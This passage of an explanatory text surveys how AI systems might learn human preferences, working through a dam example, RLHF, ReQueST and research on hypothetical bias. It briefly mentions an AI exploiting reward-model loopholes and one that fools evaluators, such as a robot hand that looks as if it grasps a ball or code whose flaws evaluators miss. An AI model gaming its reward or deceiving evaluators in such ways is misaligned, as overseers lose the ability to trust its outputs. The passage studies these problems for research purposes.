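Having the required rank also doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Three policies under which a rival enters the market with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can provide enough independent equations, but small differences between policies greatly increase the data needed. When the differences are a tenth as large, learning how a firm's payoff depends on one rival takes about a hundred times as much data. Liu and Lin examined 2,204 quarterly observations of American Airlines and Southwest on 241 routes, where Southwest was active 95.4 percent of the time. Even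 for the best-measured payoff difference that depended on Southwest, the confidence interval was 52.7 units wide, while American's observed behaviour spanned 8.9. They estimate that narrowing the interval to that span would take about 35 times as much information.

### A petition at the dam

An AI system can learn more about how residents value the releases if residents have some influence over them. Suppose residents can sign a petition, losing 0.3 units of utility in time and trouble, and each signature cuts the chance of a large release by 0.5. If Vera plants in the better spot either way, a small release is worth 6 to her and a large one 5. Signing gains her $0.5\times1-0.3=0.2$, so she signs. For Karl, a small release is worth 6 and a large one 8. Signing would leave him worse off by $0.5\times2+0.3=1.3$, so he doesn't. If they choose noisily with $\sigma=1$, Vera signs about 55 percent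 of the time and Karl about 21 percent.

The residents' planting had already revealed everything about their utilities except how much more $f$ adds after a large release than after a small one. This amount, $d$, is 0 for Vera and 3 for Karl. Signing is worth $0.5(1-d)-0.3$, which is positive if $d$ is below 0.4. A single choice to sign or not therefore shows only whether a resident's $d$ is above or below 0.4. An observer can find $d$ itself by varying the cost of signing or, if residents make mistakes at a known rate, by counting how often they sign.

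The inference also depends on what residents believe about the petition. If Vera thought that her signature would cut the chance of a large release by only 0.2, signing wouldn't be worth the trouble and she would stay at home. An observer who assumed that she expected a cut of 0.5 would then conclude that $d$ was above 0.4, as it is for Karl. Residents may also sign for reasons unrelated to the river, such as to please the neighbour collecting signatures.

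### Votes, vetoes, switches and payments

A vote in a local referendum is like a petition with very little influence. If Vera's ballot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, it is worth 0.0001 to her, which is much less than the effort of walking to the polling station. Whether she votes is therefore probably better evidence of her sense of duty than of her preferences about the river. But once she is in the booth, ticking either box takes the same effort, so her ballot can show which release she prefers, though little about how strongly. This assumes that she votes sincerely. With three releases on the ballot, she might vote for her second choice because she expects her favourite to lose.

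A *veto* lets a resident reject the system's announced release and get a fixed default instead. If the default is the small release, Vera vetoes the large one and Karl lets it through. With ten possible releases, the rates at which a noisy chooser vetoes the other nine would supply all nine missing numbers, because each rate measures one release against the default. But residents have to see the announcement and know what a veto leads to. If Vera suspects that the system will respond with something worse, she may accept a large release that she dislikes, and if she never saw the announcement, we can't infer anything about her preferences from the fact that she didn't veto.

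Switching the AI system on or off is a cruder choice, because residents have to judge everything the system does at once. Suppose the system makes a large release every other spring, and without it the dam makes one every spring. Vera gains 0.5 per spring on average by leaving the system on, and Karl gains 1 by switching it off. Each resident's choice gives only one comparison, no matter how many different releases there are. Each choice also depends on what the resident expects to happen with and without the system. A resident who trusts it to foresee floods might leave it on despite disliking most of its releases.

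Letting residents pay for a different policy would also show how strong their preferences are, even if they never made mistakes. If a unit of utility is worth 100 euros to both, Vera would pay up to 100 euros to get the small release instead of the large one, and Karl would pay up to 200 euros for the opposite. These amounts measure their preferences only if both believe that paying changes the release and that nobody else will pay if they don't. When many people want the same release, each may wait for the others to pay for it. Payments are also an unreliable way to compare how much different people care, because a rich resident will usually pay more than a poor one who cares just as much.

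### What uncertain decisions reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, by Laidlaw and Russell, studies yes-or-no decisions by people who can't be sure which answer is right, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A doctor who minimises expected harm treats everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least $c$, where $c$ is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of missing a heart attack. If a doctor's threshold is 20 percent, they consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. With a perfect test, every doctor who wanted to be right would treat the same patients, so no amount of data would reveal $c$.

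To find $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p_c$ would be 1, and 185 decisions would locate the threshold to within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence. When close cases are rare, it takes proportionally more.

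The same model describes how Vera and Karl respond to forecasts, and both have a threshold of one third. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the costs of the four possible results affect behaviour only through $c$, which does not depend on how much better it is not to have a heart attack in the first place. Choices under uncertainty therefore show how people weigh their possible mistakes, but not how they rank events they can't affect.

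Once people have some influence over the outcome, however, uncertainty makes their choices more informative. If the engineers vary how much a signature changes the odds, Vera starts to sign when it cuts the chance of a large release by more than 0.3. Since signing lowers her utility by 0.3, she must prefer the small release by exactly 1. If she never made mistakes and could press a button that was certain to work, with no loss of utility, her choice would show only which release she prefers.

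People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this with a utility function $U$ of the total reward, and assume that a person maximises the average value of

$$U(r_1+r_2+\dots+r_H)$$

over $H$ steps. If $U$ curves upwards, the person seeks risk, and if it curves downwards, they avoid it. Someone might choose a certain 50 euros when they have earned nothing so far, but gamble on getting 150 euros or nothing when they already have 1,000 in their wallet. Standard IRL models don't allow earlier earnings to matter in this way. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step task, 10 gave answers that depended on past events and not just on the current situation.

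Behaviour in a single environment can fit several versions of $U$, and these may share no optimal policy once the rewards or transition probabilities change. Lazzati and Metelli prove that optimal behaviour across all possible environments determines $U$ uniquely if the observer already knows the reward. They leave the harder problem of learning $U$ and the reward together to later work. The method could help an AI system decide whether a farmer would accept an occasional flood for a better average harvest. But the system would need to know in advance how much the farmer gains from each outcome, and we lack that information for the river itself.

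### Choices that nobody can set up

To learn from real choices whether residents would rather have a burst dam or a ten-year drought, an engineer would have to make one of these disasters depend on what the residents do. Pretending that it did would be dishonest, and would work only while the residents believed it.

Choices that slightly change the probability of a disaster are easier to find. If a resident considers a burst dam a million units worse than an ordinary spring, they should accept up to one unit of trouble to reduce the probability of a burst by one in a million. But people find it hard to judge such small probabilities. A resident who thinks the reduction is one in 100,000 will accept up to ten units, and an observer who uses the true figure will infer that the resident considers the disaster ten times as bad as they do. For an outcome that nobody has thought of yet, such as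 one that only a future AI system could bring about, people don't have even a rough probability to act on.

### Values or mistakes?

So far, we have assumed that we know how people turn their preferences into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop this assumption. They call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a *planner*, and it includes a person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. So if we know nothing about the planner, we can't rule out any reward function by observing behaviour.

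Observing Vera in more environments doesn't necessarily reveal her preferences. Her signature may mean that she prefers small releases and acts sensibly, or that she prefers large releases and reliably does the opposite of what would get her one. Both explanations also fit any veto or payment she might make, because someone who always acts against their own wishes will do so in every environment.

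The second explanation sounds absurd, but preferring simple explanations (Occam's razor) doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. In any reasonable programming language, turning an explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one inside the planner. This barely lengthens the program, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

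Other absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. Another is that their only reward comes from doing exactly what they do at each moment. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain hardly anything else. A reasonable explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that this makes the reasonable explanation more complex than the absurd ones.

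Armstrong and Mindermann propose extra assumptions, which they call *normative assumptions*, about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely. People must already share some of these, because they constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The noisy choice model is one such assumption, but it is too strong because it leaves no room for systematic bias. Armstrong and Mindermann see more promise in a method that starts from noisy choice and then adjusts the planner to fit the behaviour of people with systematic biases.

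Laidlaw and Russell assume that people prefer right decisions to wrong ones, which rules out the explanation with every preference reversed. They also assume that people use the best rule they can find within some limited set. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, learning the doctor's threshold takes about as many decisions as it would for a doctor who decides optimally. If the observer doesn't know, it takes more decisions and requires a further technical condition on the possible rules. If the observer assumed only that the doctor's decisions were close to optimal, even unlimited data would not identify the threshold.

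For the petition, it would be enough to assume that, apart from random mistakes, residents who understand it sign when the change in the odds is worth the trouble to them. Most people would probably find this assumption reasonable, but no number of signatures could confirm it.

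## How can an AI ask about outcomes that only it can bring about?

Even if nobody will let Vera run the dam, an engineer can ask her which release she would pick if she controlled it. To answer, she has to compare the releases, which she never does when she plants.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose an AI system has fitted a utility function $U$ to Vera's planting and lacks only the unidentified term $f$. If she says how much better it would be to plant in spot $h$ after release $a$ than in spot $h'$ after release $a'$, the system learns

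$$[U(h,a)+f(a)]-[U(h',a')+f(a')].$$

The AI already knows both values of $U$, so it can work out $f(a)-f(a')$. With $m$ possible releases, $m-1$ such comparisons determine $f$ up to a constant that doesn't matter, provided they connect all the releases. Comparing the smallest release with each of the others is enough. Further comparisons are redundant, but they can expose mistakes. For example, if Vera prefers small to medium by 1 and medium to large by 2, she should prefer small to large by 3.

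The count assumes that people can say how much better one outcome is than another, but usually they only say which one they prefer. Ranking ten releases from such answers takes at least 22 questions even if the person never errs, because there are about 3.6 million possible rankings and each answer can at best rule out half of those that remain. If the AI only needs to find the favourite, nine questions are enough.

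People sometimes answer wrongly. The small release is worth 6 to Vera and the large one 5, so under the noisy choice model with $\sigma=1$ she gives the right answer with probability $e^6/(e^6+e^5)$, about 73 percent. Karl, who prefers the large release by 2, gets it right 88 percent of the time. If Vera's errors were independent, the majority of three answers would be right 82 percent of the time and the majority of eleven about 95 percent. But someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, so asking again may add very little.

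The wording of the question can also change the answer. If Vera imagines that her beds are already on the terrace, she compares 4 with 5 and should pick the large release. The system knows from her planting that moving to the river is worth 2 to her after a small release, so it can correct for this if it knows what she imagined. Otherwise, it will draw the wrong conclusion even though she answered honestly.

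### Feedback as a choice from a set

A general account of such evidence comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from some set of options $C$, which may be explicit or only implied. A *grounding* $\psi$ translates each option $c$ into the robot behaviour it stands for, and the noisy choice model then applies to the reward of that behaviour:

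$$P(c\,|\,r,C)=\frac{\exp\{r(\psi(c))/\sigma\}}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\{r(\psi(c'))/\sigma\}}.$$

In a comparison, the set contains the two behaviours the person sees. In a demonstration, it contains everything the person could have done instead, although nobody lists these alternatives. When someone corrects a robot arm by pushing it, the set contains every push they could have given, and the grounding turns each push into a smooth change of the arm's whole path. The table applies this to the dam.

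| Evidence | Set of options | What it reveals about $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| planting (demonstration) | all plantings after the same release | nothing |
| answer about two releases (comparison) | the two outcomes in the question | the difference between them |
| turning the gate by hand (correction) | all gate settings within reach | differences between those settings |
| switching the system off | off, or leaving it on | one comparison between the two policies |

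The term $f$ cancels whenever all the options in the set share the same AI action. Residents need some control over the dam to correct the gate or switch the system off, but they don't need any to compare outcomes, because asking a question can put any two outcomes in the same set, as long as someone can describe them.

Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer may guess an implicit set wrongly. Suppose the engineer asks the open question "What release would you like?" and Vera assumes that the law forbids very small ones. Her answer is then no evidence of how she feels about very small releases, but the engineer may think she has rejected them. The engineer can avoid this mistake by naming the two releases in the question.

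Jeon and colleagues also let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request. The robot learned most from demonstrations at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. In the dam example, the AI would need comparisons from the start.

### Rating what an AI has produced

Developers of language models already collect such judgements when they train models on people's ratings and comparisons of answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, name ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems trained with such techniques. The evaluators did not write the answers, and often could not have. An answer is an AI-controlled event, so rating it gives direct evidence of a preference that the evaluator's own actions might never reveal.

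People who rate an outcome also compare it with an implicit set of options. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations. If Vera expected a flood, she might give a medium release a good mark even though she would have preferred a small one. She would be comparing the medium release with the flood, so a system that took her mark as an absolute score would overestimate how much she likes medium releases.

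### Inventing behaviour to ask about

An AI system that asks only about things it has already done will learn little about what it might do later. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that asks about invented behaviour. ReQueST first learns a model of the environment from recorded data, then uses it to generate short sequences of hypothetical behaviour. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and ReQueST trains a reward model on the labels. After several rounds of labelling and training, it uses the reward model to plan real actions.

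The system looks for four kinds of sequence: those whose reward is most uncertain, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like any it has already asked about. Asking about sequences with high predicted reward can reveal a loophole in the reward model before the system exploits it in reality.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a runaway trolley. One reward function favours saving as many people as possible, and another favours never diverting the trolley towards anyone. Both lead to the same choice whenever one of the tracks is empty or the trolley is already heading for the smaller group. To tell the two apart, the system asks about the rare case in which the trolley is heading for the larger group and there are also people on the other track. Asking Vera and Karl about releases serves the same purpose.

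In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training it started near the goal and far from the trap, but in the test it started near the trap. Methods whose queries covered only behaviour in the training environment never learned that the trap was dangerous, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST's queries covered the trap without the agent having to go there. It learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one in the test.

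The users in these experiments were computer programs with access to the correct reward, so they could answer any question. Some questions can be too strange for people to answer. ReQueST has a setting that makes its sequences more realistic but less informative. Unrealistic sequences were essential in the trap experiment, but realistic ones worked best in a car-racing game.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a virtual arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. They spent another ten hours watching clips the model generated and drawing a curve for the reward at each moment. The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard agent that learned by trial and error collected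 all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Overall, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, and those that remained were contractors' mistakes while exploring.

This shows that people can teach a goal by judging imagined behaviour. It is weaker evidence that such judgements reveal what people want, because Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to reward getting closer to an apple and staying away from the edge. A resident judging clips of the river would not be told what to reward.

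The person also has to recognise a bad outcome. That is easy with a fall from a ledge, but Rahtz and colleagues expect this assumption to become too strong if future systems tamper in ways that people can't recognise. The environment model has to be accurate as well. If it wrongly shows large releases leaving the cellars dry, Vera may approve of a river that the dam can't produce.

### First reactions to new questions

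Stuart Armstrong observes that people have only a few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about their taste in music, but could if a friend asked. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he defines a hypothetical as a short intervention, such as a question, an email or something on a television in the background, that makes a person picture a situation and judge it. The judgement counts even if the person doesn't express it.

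Armstrong then imagines a complete list of the judgements that every possible short intervention would produce within, say, a week. Each intervention has to be the first in that period, so that the list records the person's own reactions and not the effect of a long series of questions. *One-step* hypotheticals raise an issue that is new to the person, for example whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The aim is to learn what people would think when they first meet the issue, not what they would think if they were wiser or better informed.

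Nobody could carry out all these interventions, so the AI system would have to estimate their results. Armstrong expects many of the results to contradict one another, because people respond differently depending on the wording, the time and who is asking. In the notation $f(a,c)$, where $c$ stands for the conditions under which someone forms a judgement, his list shows how the ranking changes with $c$. He expects more contradictions on new issues than on familiar ones, but thinks the pattern of contradictions is also informative.

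A reader objected that such questions may force people to make a choice, which they then defend to seem consistent. Armstrong replied that the answers would partly reveal existing preferences and partly create new ones. He thought the later defence was irrelevant because the interventions are hypothetical. That is right for interventions that the system only simulates, but it needs real answers to learn how a person reacts, and people may well defend those answers.

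The person only needs to understand the question, which makes the method easy to apply but limits what we can learn from it. A resident who hears that a release schedule will "slightly alter the groundwater" may react at once, but they are reacting to the phrase and may know nothing about the consequences.

### Questions that fail or do harm

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed *dialogic reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system can ask questions in a formal language and attach an explanation to each. In a simplified version, the system can either ask another question or take an action, which earns a reward and ends the game. A "good" question gets an answer, a "bad" one gets none, and an "ugly" one ends the game with no reward. A question might be ugly because it manipulates the person. Whether a question is good, bad or ugly can depend on its explanation.

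The system doesn't know in advance which questions a person would understand or which might harm them, but it can ask about a question before posing it. Before showing Vera a detailed simulation of a burst dam, it could ask whether she would understand it and whether seeing it might harm her. Kosoy posed the problem of finding conditions under which a system could ask only a few questions and still do nearly as well as if it had known the person's beliefs from the start.

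The person needs beliefs about what would happen if the AI acted differently. Kosoy suggests treating the choice of the AI's whole policy as the person's own action, as though they were programming it. Everything the AI then does is part of the outcome of that choice. Vera could consider which program she would install at the dam, even though she will never install one.

In this version, the answers are what the person expects to happen, and the system succeeds if it does well as judged by the person's beliefs. If Vera wrongly thinks that large releases poison the soil, a system that learned her beliefs perfectly would avoid large releases for no good reason. To prevent this, it would need to separate what she wants from what she expects.

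### Simulated situations

Instead of asking the resident, an AI system could in principle watch them run a simulated dam, as in the thought experiment from *What is ambitious value learning?*. The essay points out that assuming such data is available hides practical problems, such as an AI system acting on a utility function it hasn't finished learning.

The resident would have to understand the simulated dam, though not that the choice was hypothetical. They would also need memories of running the dam, and someone with twenty years of such memories may not want the same things as a gardener who has never operated the gates.

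### Judging a clip by what comes next

All these methods have to present outcomes in a manageable form, often as a short clip. Skalse and colleagues showed that comparisons of trajectory fragments can in theory identify rewards, if people judge a fragment only by the rewards inside it. But people may also consider what will happen after the clip ends.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it taking a single step to the left edge of a grid, and the other shows it taking two steps towards the treasure on the right. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the second clip, while someone who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, close to the treasure, will prefer the first. Both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, and they disagree only about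 how the grid works.

Marklund and Van Roy compare three models of how people score a clip. The simplest, *partial return*, adds up only the rewards inside it. *Cumulative advantage* measures how close each action in the clip comes to the best possible one, and learning from it requires the person's beliefs about the environment to be correct. If someone wrongly believes in the shortcut, an AI system that knows better and uses this model will conclude that they love the left edge. *Bootstrapped return* adds a separate term for what the person expects afterwards:

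$$r(s_0,a_0)+\dots+r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})+V(s_T).$$

Here $s_T$ is the last state in the clip, and $V(s_T)$ is the person's estimate of the future from there, which can be wrong.

Suppose Karl sees two clips of spring, one with a small release and one with a large release. The springs are worth 6 and 8 to him, but the second clip ends with an empty reservoir, and he wrongly believes that this will make the summer worse for him by 3. He therefore compares 6 with 5 and prefers the clip with the small release. A system that assumed he was judging only the spring would wrongly conclude that he values the spring with the small release more. The engineer could start the second clip with a fuller reservoir so that both clips end with equally full ones. $V$ would then be the same for both, and Karl would compare 6 with 8.

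Alternatively, a system can learn $r$ and $V$ together from many comparisons and then discard $V$. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this gives a reward function that ranks whole futures correctly, even if the person's expectations are false. They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. One of them believed there were shortcuts through the walls, but the method recovered the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, but fewer when the two clips being compared ended in the same square.

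The method is also fairly safe when people judge only what is in the clip, because a $V$ of zero everywhere then fits their choices. Marklund and Van Roy show, however, that if people do think ahead, a system that assumes partial return can learn the wrong rewards.

The proof assumes that people expect the effects of each clip to fade eventually. This is plausible for one spring's release but not for an intervention that wipes out a species of fish for good. People must also understand what happens within each clip, though they can be wrong about what happens afterward.

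### When people misunderstand what they see

Lang and Forré deal with people who misunderstand the clip itself. In an early experiment, an AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it had succeeded when the hand was only between the ball and the camera, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A system that knew what they believed could still have learned from their feedback that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

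To make use of this, Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features. Let $\lambda_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in what the AI system really did, $\epsilon_i$ the strength that the evaluator believes it has, and $R_i$ its value to the evaluator. Then

$$\text{true value}=\sum_i \lambda_i R_i,\qquad \text{feedback}=\sum_i \epsilon_i R_i.$$

Suppose an evaluator values working code at 5 and a security flaw at −8. If a program works but has a flaw that the evaluator misses, they score it 5 instead of −3. If they never notice any flaws, their scores would be the same whether they valued flaws at −8 or +8. A system that learned from these scores might even infer that they like flaws.

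Now they see a second working program in which the flaw is obvious, and give it −3. If the system has information that they noticed this flaw but missed the one in the first program, it can subtract 5 from −3, calculate that a flaw is worth −8, and correct the first score. The evaluator doesn't have to understand every program. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true value of all possible behaviour if combinations of the features that evaluators believe they see can reproduce the actual features of anything the AI system could do. To meet this condition, evaluators must sometimes notice each harmful feature that can occur.

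The harder requirement is to know what evaluators believe. The system's model of their beliefs must be able to represent their true values and their feedback together, though it doesn't need to be exact. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model to describe what really happened. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, they would show the same model only what the evaluator saw, instruct it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They call these ideas preliminary and don't test them. An earlier version of a model may miss different things than a person does, and a model that can imitate a person's answers may not represent their beliefs internally.

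The two release schedules differ only in how minerals move through the groundwater. If residents never notice the minerals in any clip, their feedback can't show how much they care about them. Showing residents a garden that the minerals had visibly ruined could provide that information, if the system knew which effects they had noticed and what they thought had caused them.

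## How well do answers, ratings and brain activity predict real choices?

When an engineer asks Vera which release she would pick, she gives up nothing by answering and may never have to live with the result. Economists have asked such questions for decades, usually to price things that nobody sells, and have often compared the answers with what people did when real money was involved.

### The gap between saying and paying

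*Hypothetical bias* is the systematic difference between what people say they would choose and what they do choose. Usually, people say they would pay more than they really do. In a 2001 meta-analysis, the economists John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) included only studies that used the same procedure for hypothetical and real payments, and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of 1.35 and a mean of 2.6. The gap was therefore modest in most studies but very large in a few.

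Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2013), in *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions*, compared hypothetical and real decisions about buying 189 snacks. They invited 365 people to a laboratory in the middle of the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and kept them there for half an hour with nothing else to eat. One group decided whether to buy each snack at 25 cents and at 75 cents, knowing that one of their decisions would be carried out. Another group answered the same questions hypothetically. On average, 31 percent of the hypothetical group said they would buy a snack, while 24 percent of the group making real decisions chose to buy it.

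The hypothetical answers were even further off about the effect of price. *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the same data, reports that raising the price to 75 cents reduced real purchases by 7.5 percentage points and hypothetical ones by 15.9. People may exaggerate how strongly they react to whatever a question draws their attention to. If so, a resident who is asked only about releases may seem to care about them twice as much as they really do. The answers were still very informative, because the snacks that more people said they would buy were usually the ones that more people bought (a correlation of 0.75).

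Researchers have tried to reduce the bias by changing the question. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor (1999) read people a "cheap talk" script, telling them that respondents tend to exaggerate and asking them to answer as if they really had to pay. The script removed the bias in their experiments, but List later found that it worked on ordinary sports card buyers and not on experienced dealers. Patricia Champ and colleagues (1997) asked people whether they would donate money to remove old roads near the Grand Canyon, and how sure they were. When they counted only the people who were completely certain, the answers were close to real donations.

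The snack experiment shows why such repairs shouldn't be trusted without real purchases to check them against. The cheap talk script made the estimated price effect less accurate, at 18.8 points. Counting only people who said they were "very likely" to buy reduced the estimate to 12.9. Asking what other people of the same gender would do gave 9.1, which was close to the real effect, but these answers correlated less with real purchases than the ordinary hypothetical answers did. Bernheim and colleagues suspect that people were answering more randomly, which would shrink the apparent effect of price.

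### Pricing a coast that most people never visit

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Most Americans had never been to that coast and never would, so their purchases couldn't show what its condition was worth to them. The state of Alaska commissioned Richard Carson and colleagues to ask people across the United States whether they would vote for a programme to prevent another such spill if it cost their household a given amount in tax. The median household was willing to pay about $31, which came to $2.8 billion nationwide.

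Exxon paid for research that attacked the method of valuing nature by asking people what they would pay to protect it. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars. If the answers measured how much people valued the birds, they should have risen by more than 8 dollars when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman concluded that respondents were mostly expressing a general wish to do good, and had no definite preference about birds for a survey to find.

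Defenders of such surveys replied that respondents could reasonably have considered all three losses small, because the survey also told them that even the largest was about 2 percent of the population. Many other surveys found that people would pay more to protect more. The bird study is strong evidence that a survey can produce a number that looks like a preference but isn't one, though not that all surveys do.

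In 1993 a panel convened by NOAA, the US government's ocean agency, and led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point for assessing damages in court. It recommended interviewing people in person, asking them to vote on a programme at a stated cost, reminding them of other things they could spend the money on, and checking that their answers responded to the size of the damage. NOAA then proposed halving the stated values by default to allow for exaggeration. Halving may be sensible for goods with observed prices, but nobody could check whether it was right for an unspoiled coast, which had no such price.

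### When respondents think their answers matter

Carson and Theodore Groves (2007) objected that the literature on hypothetical bias mixed different kinds of questions. They call a survey *consequential* if respondents care about the result and believe that their answers might influence it. Suppose a resident would pay up to 20 euros for a change in the releases, and a survey asks whether they would accept a compulsory charge of 30 euros. The resident does best to say no if there is any chance that their answer will tip the decision, but otherwise has no reason to give one answer over the other.

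The same reasoning predicts when people will exaggerate. If the survey asks about a voluntary donation, saying yes makes a collection more likely, and the respondent can still refuse to give. So people may promise more than they later donate, even if they took the survey seriously. An open question about amounts gives people a different reason to exaggerate. If an AI system added up how much each resident said a release was worth to them, Vera could defeat Karl by naming a sum far above the 100 euros the small release is worth to her.

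Carson, Groves and List tested the theory in a field experiment by varying the chance that a vote would be binding. People voted much the same way at every chance above zero, but differently when the vote could not be binding. The snack experiment's results are consistent with this. Each real decision in it had a 1 in 378 chance of counting. Bernheim and colleagues gave another group a 1 in 5 chance for some of the same snacks, and that group's purchases differed from the first group's by less than 2 percentage points, well within random variation.

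For the dam, this suggests telling residents truthfully that the AI system will use their answers, and asking them to choose between water releases at a fixed cost. But their answers would then give them some weak control over the dam, which the system can offer only for releases it is actually prepared to make, so questions about a burst dam remain purely hypothetical.

### Treating biased answers as clues

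An answer can be a poor prediction and still be a good predictor. If people always said they would pay exactly twice what they pay, an observer could halve every answer and know the truth. Bernheim and colleagues developed a method that learns such a correction from real choices. They first find the statistical relationship between hypothetical answers and real choices in situations where they have both. They then ask hypothetical questions about a new situation and use the relationship to translate the answers into predicted choices. In the simplest version, the relationship is a straight line:

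$$\text{share who buy}=b_0+b_1\times\text{share who say they would buy}.$$

To test the correction, the researchers pretended that each snack had been sold at only one price and that popular snacks were more often sold at the higher price, as they might be in a shop. Comparing sales at the two prices then gave a price effect of only 2.5 points, because the higher-priced snacks were also better liked. The corrected hypothetical answers gave 7.9, close to the true 7.5. This implies that $b_1$ was about one half, so each extra percentage point of people who said they would buy a snack corresponded to about half a point more who did. Versions that used several kinds of hypothetical answer gave between 7.1 and 8.1.

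In the test that matters most for AI-controlled events, Bernheim and colleagues used real purchases at only one price, 75 cents, to predict purchases at a price outside their data. They predicted that a cut to 25 cents would raise purchases by 7.66 points, and the actual rise was 7.50. A standard economic model that inferred the effect of price from differences in serving size predicted almost three times the actual rise.

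Predicting purchases at 75 cents from purchases at 25 cents was harder than the reverse. When Bernheim and colleagues used only the 25-cent purchases, a version of the method based on the highest price people said they would pay predicted a fall of 14.7 points, nearly twice the real one. Almost every snack was worth more than 25 cents to at least half of people, so the data contained almost no unattractive offers. At 75 cents there were many, and the straight line fitted to attractive offers didn't hold for them.

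The method also worked outside the laboratory. On a website where people lend small sums to borrowers, sponsors match the money lent for some loans. Online workers judged borrowers' profiles with and without a match, and the effect of matching estimated from their corrected judgements was close to the effect measured in a randomised experiment on the website.

All these results concern groups. Bernheim and colleagues advise against using the method when each situation involves a different individual, because the relationship between answers and choices may vary from person to person. An AI system could use the method to estimate what share of residents would pick the small release if they could, but it might not be able to predict whether Vera or Karl would.

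### Brain activity without a choice

People can misreport their feelings in a survey, so some researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on what people say. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014) scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures of food without making any decisions. The researchers used part of the data to model how these brain responses related to people's actual choices. They then used the model to predict choices between foods, and choices by people, left out of that data. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

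This is more relevant to the dam than ordinary studies of decision-making in the brain, because a resident could look at pictures of releases without having any control over the releases themselves. But a scanner doesn't measure utility directly, so Smith and colleagues needed real choices to find out which patterns of activity went with wanting a food. A picture of a flood may produce strong activity because it is frightening, surprising or beautiful, and a model trained on crisps and chocolate has no examples for separating these reactions from a preference.

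Brain activity also differs between real and hypothetical decisions. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2011) found that both activated the same areas involved in valuing things, but real decisions activated them more strongly. Correcting for this difference would again require data on choices that people can really make.

### Life satisfaction and dirty air

Another approach asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, without mentioning the thing that the researcher wants to value. Economists then compare the effect of that thing with the effect of income. Suppose life satisfaction is

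$$L=\alpha\log y-\gamma q+\text{other influences},$$

where $y$ is yearly income and $q$ is the amount of pollution. If pollution rises by one unit, income has to rise by about $(\gamma/\alpha)\,y$ to leave the person equally satisfied. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=0.01$ and an income of 30,000 euros, avoiding one unit of pollution would be worth 600 euros a year.

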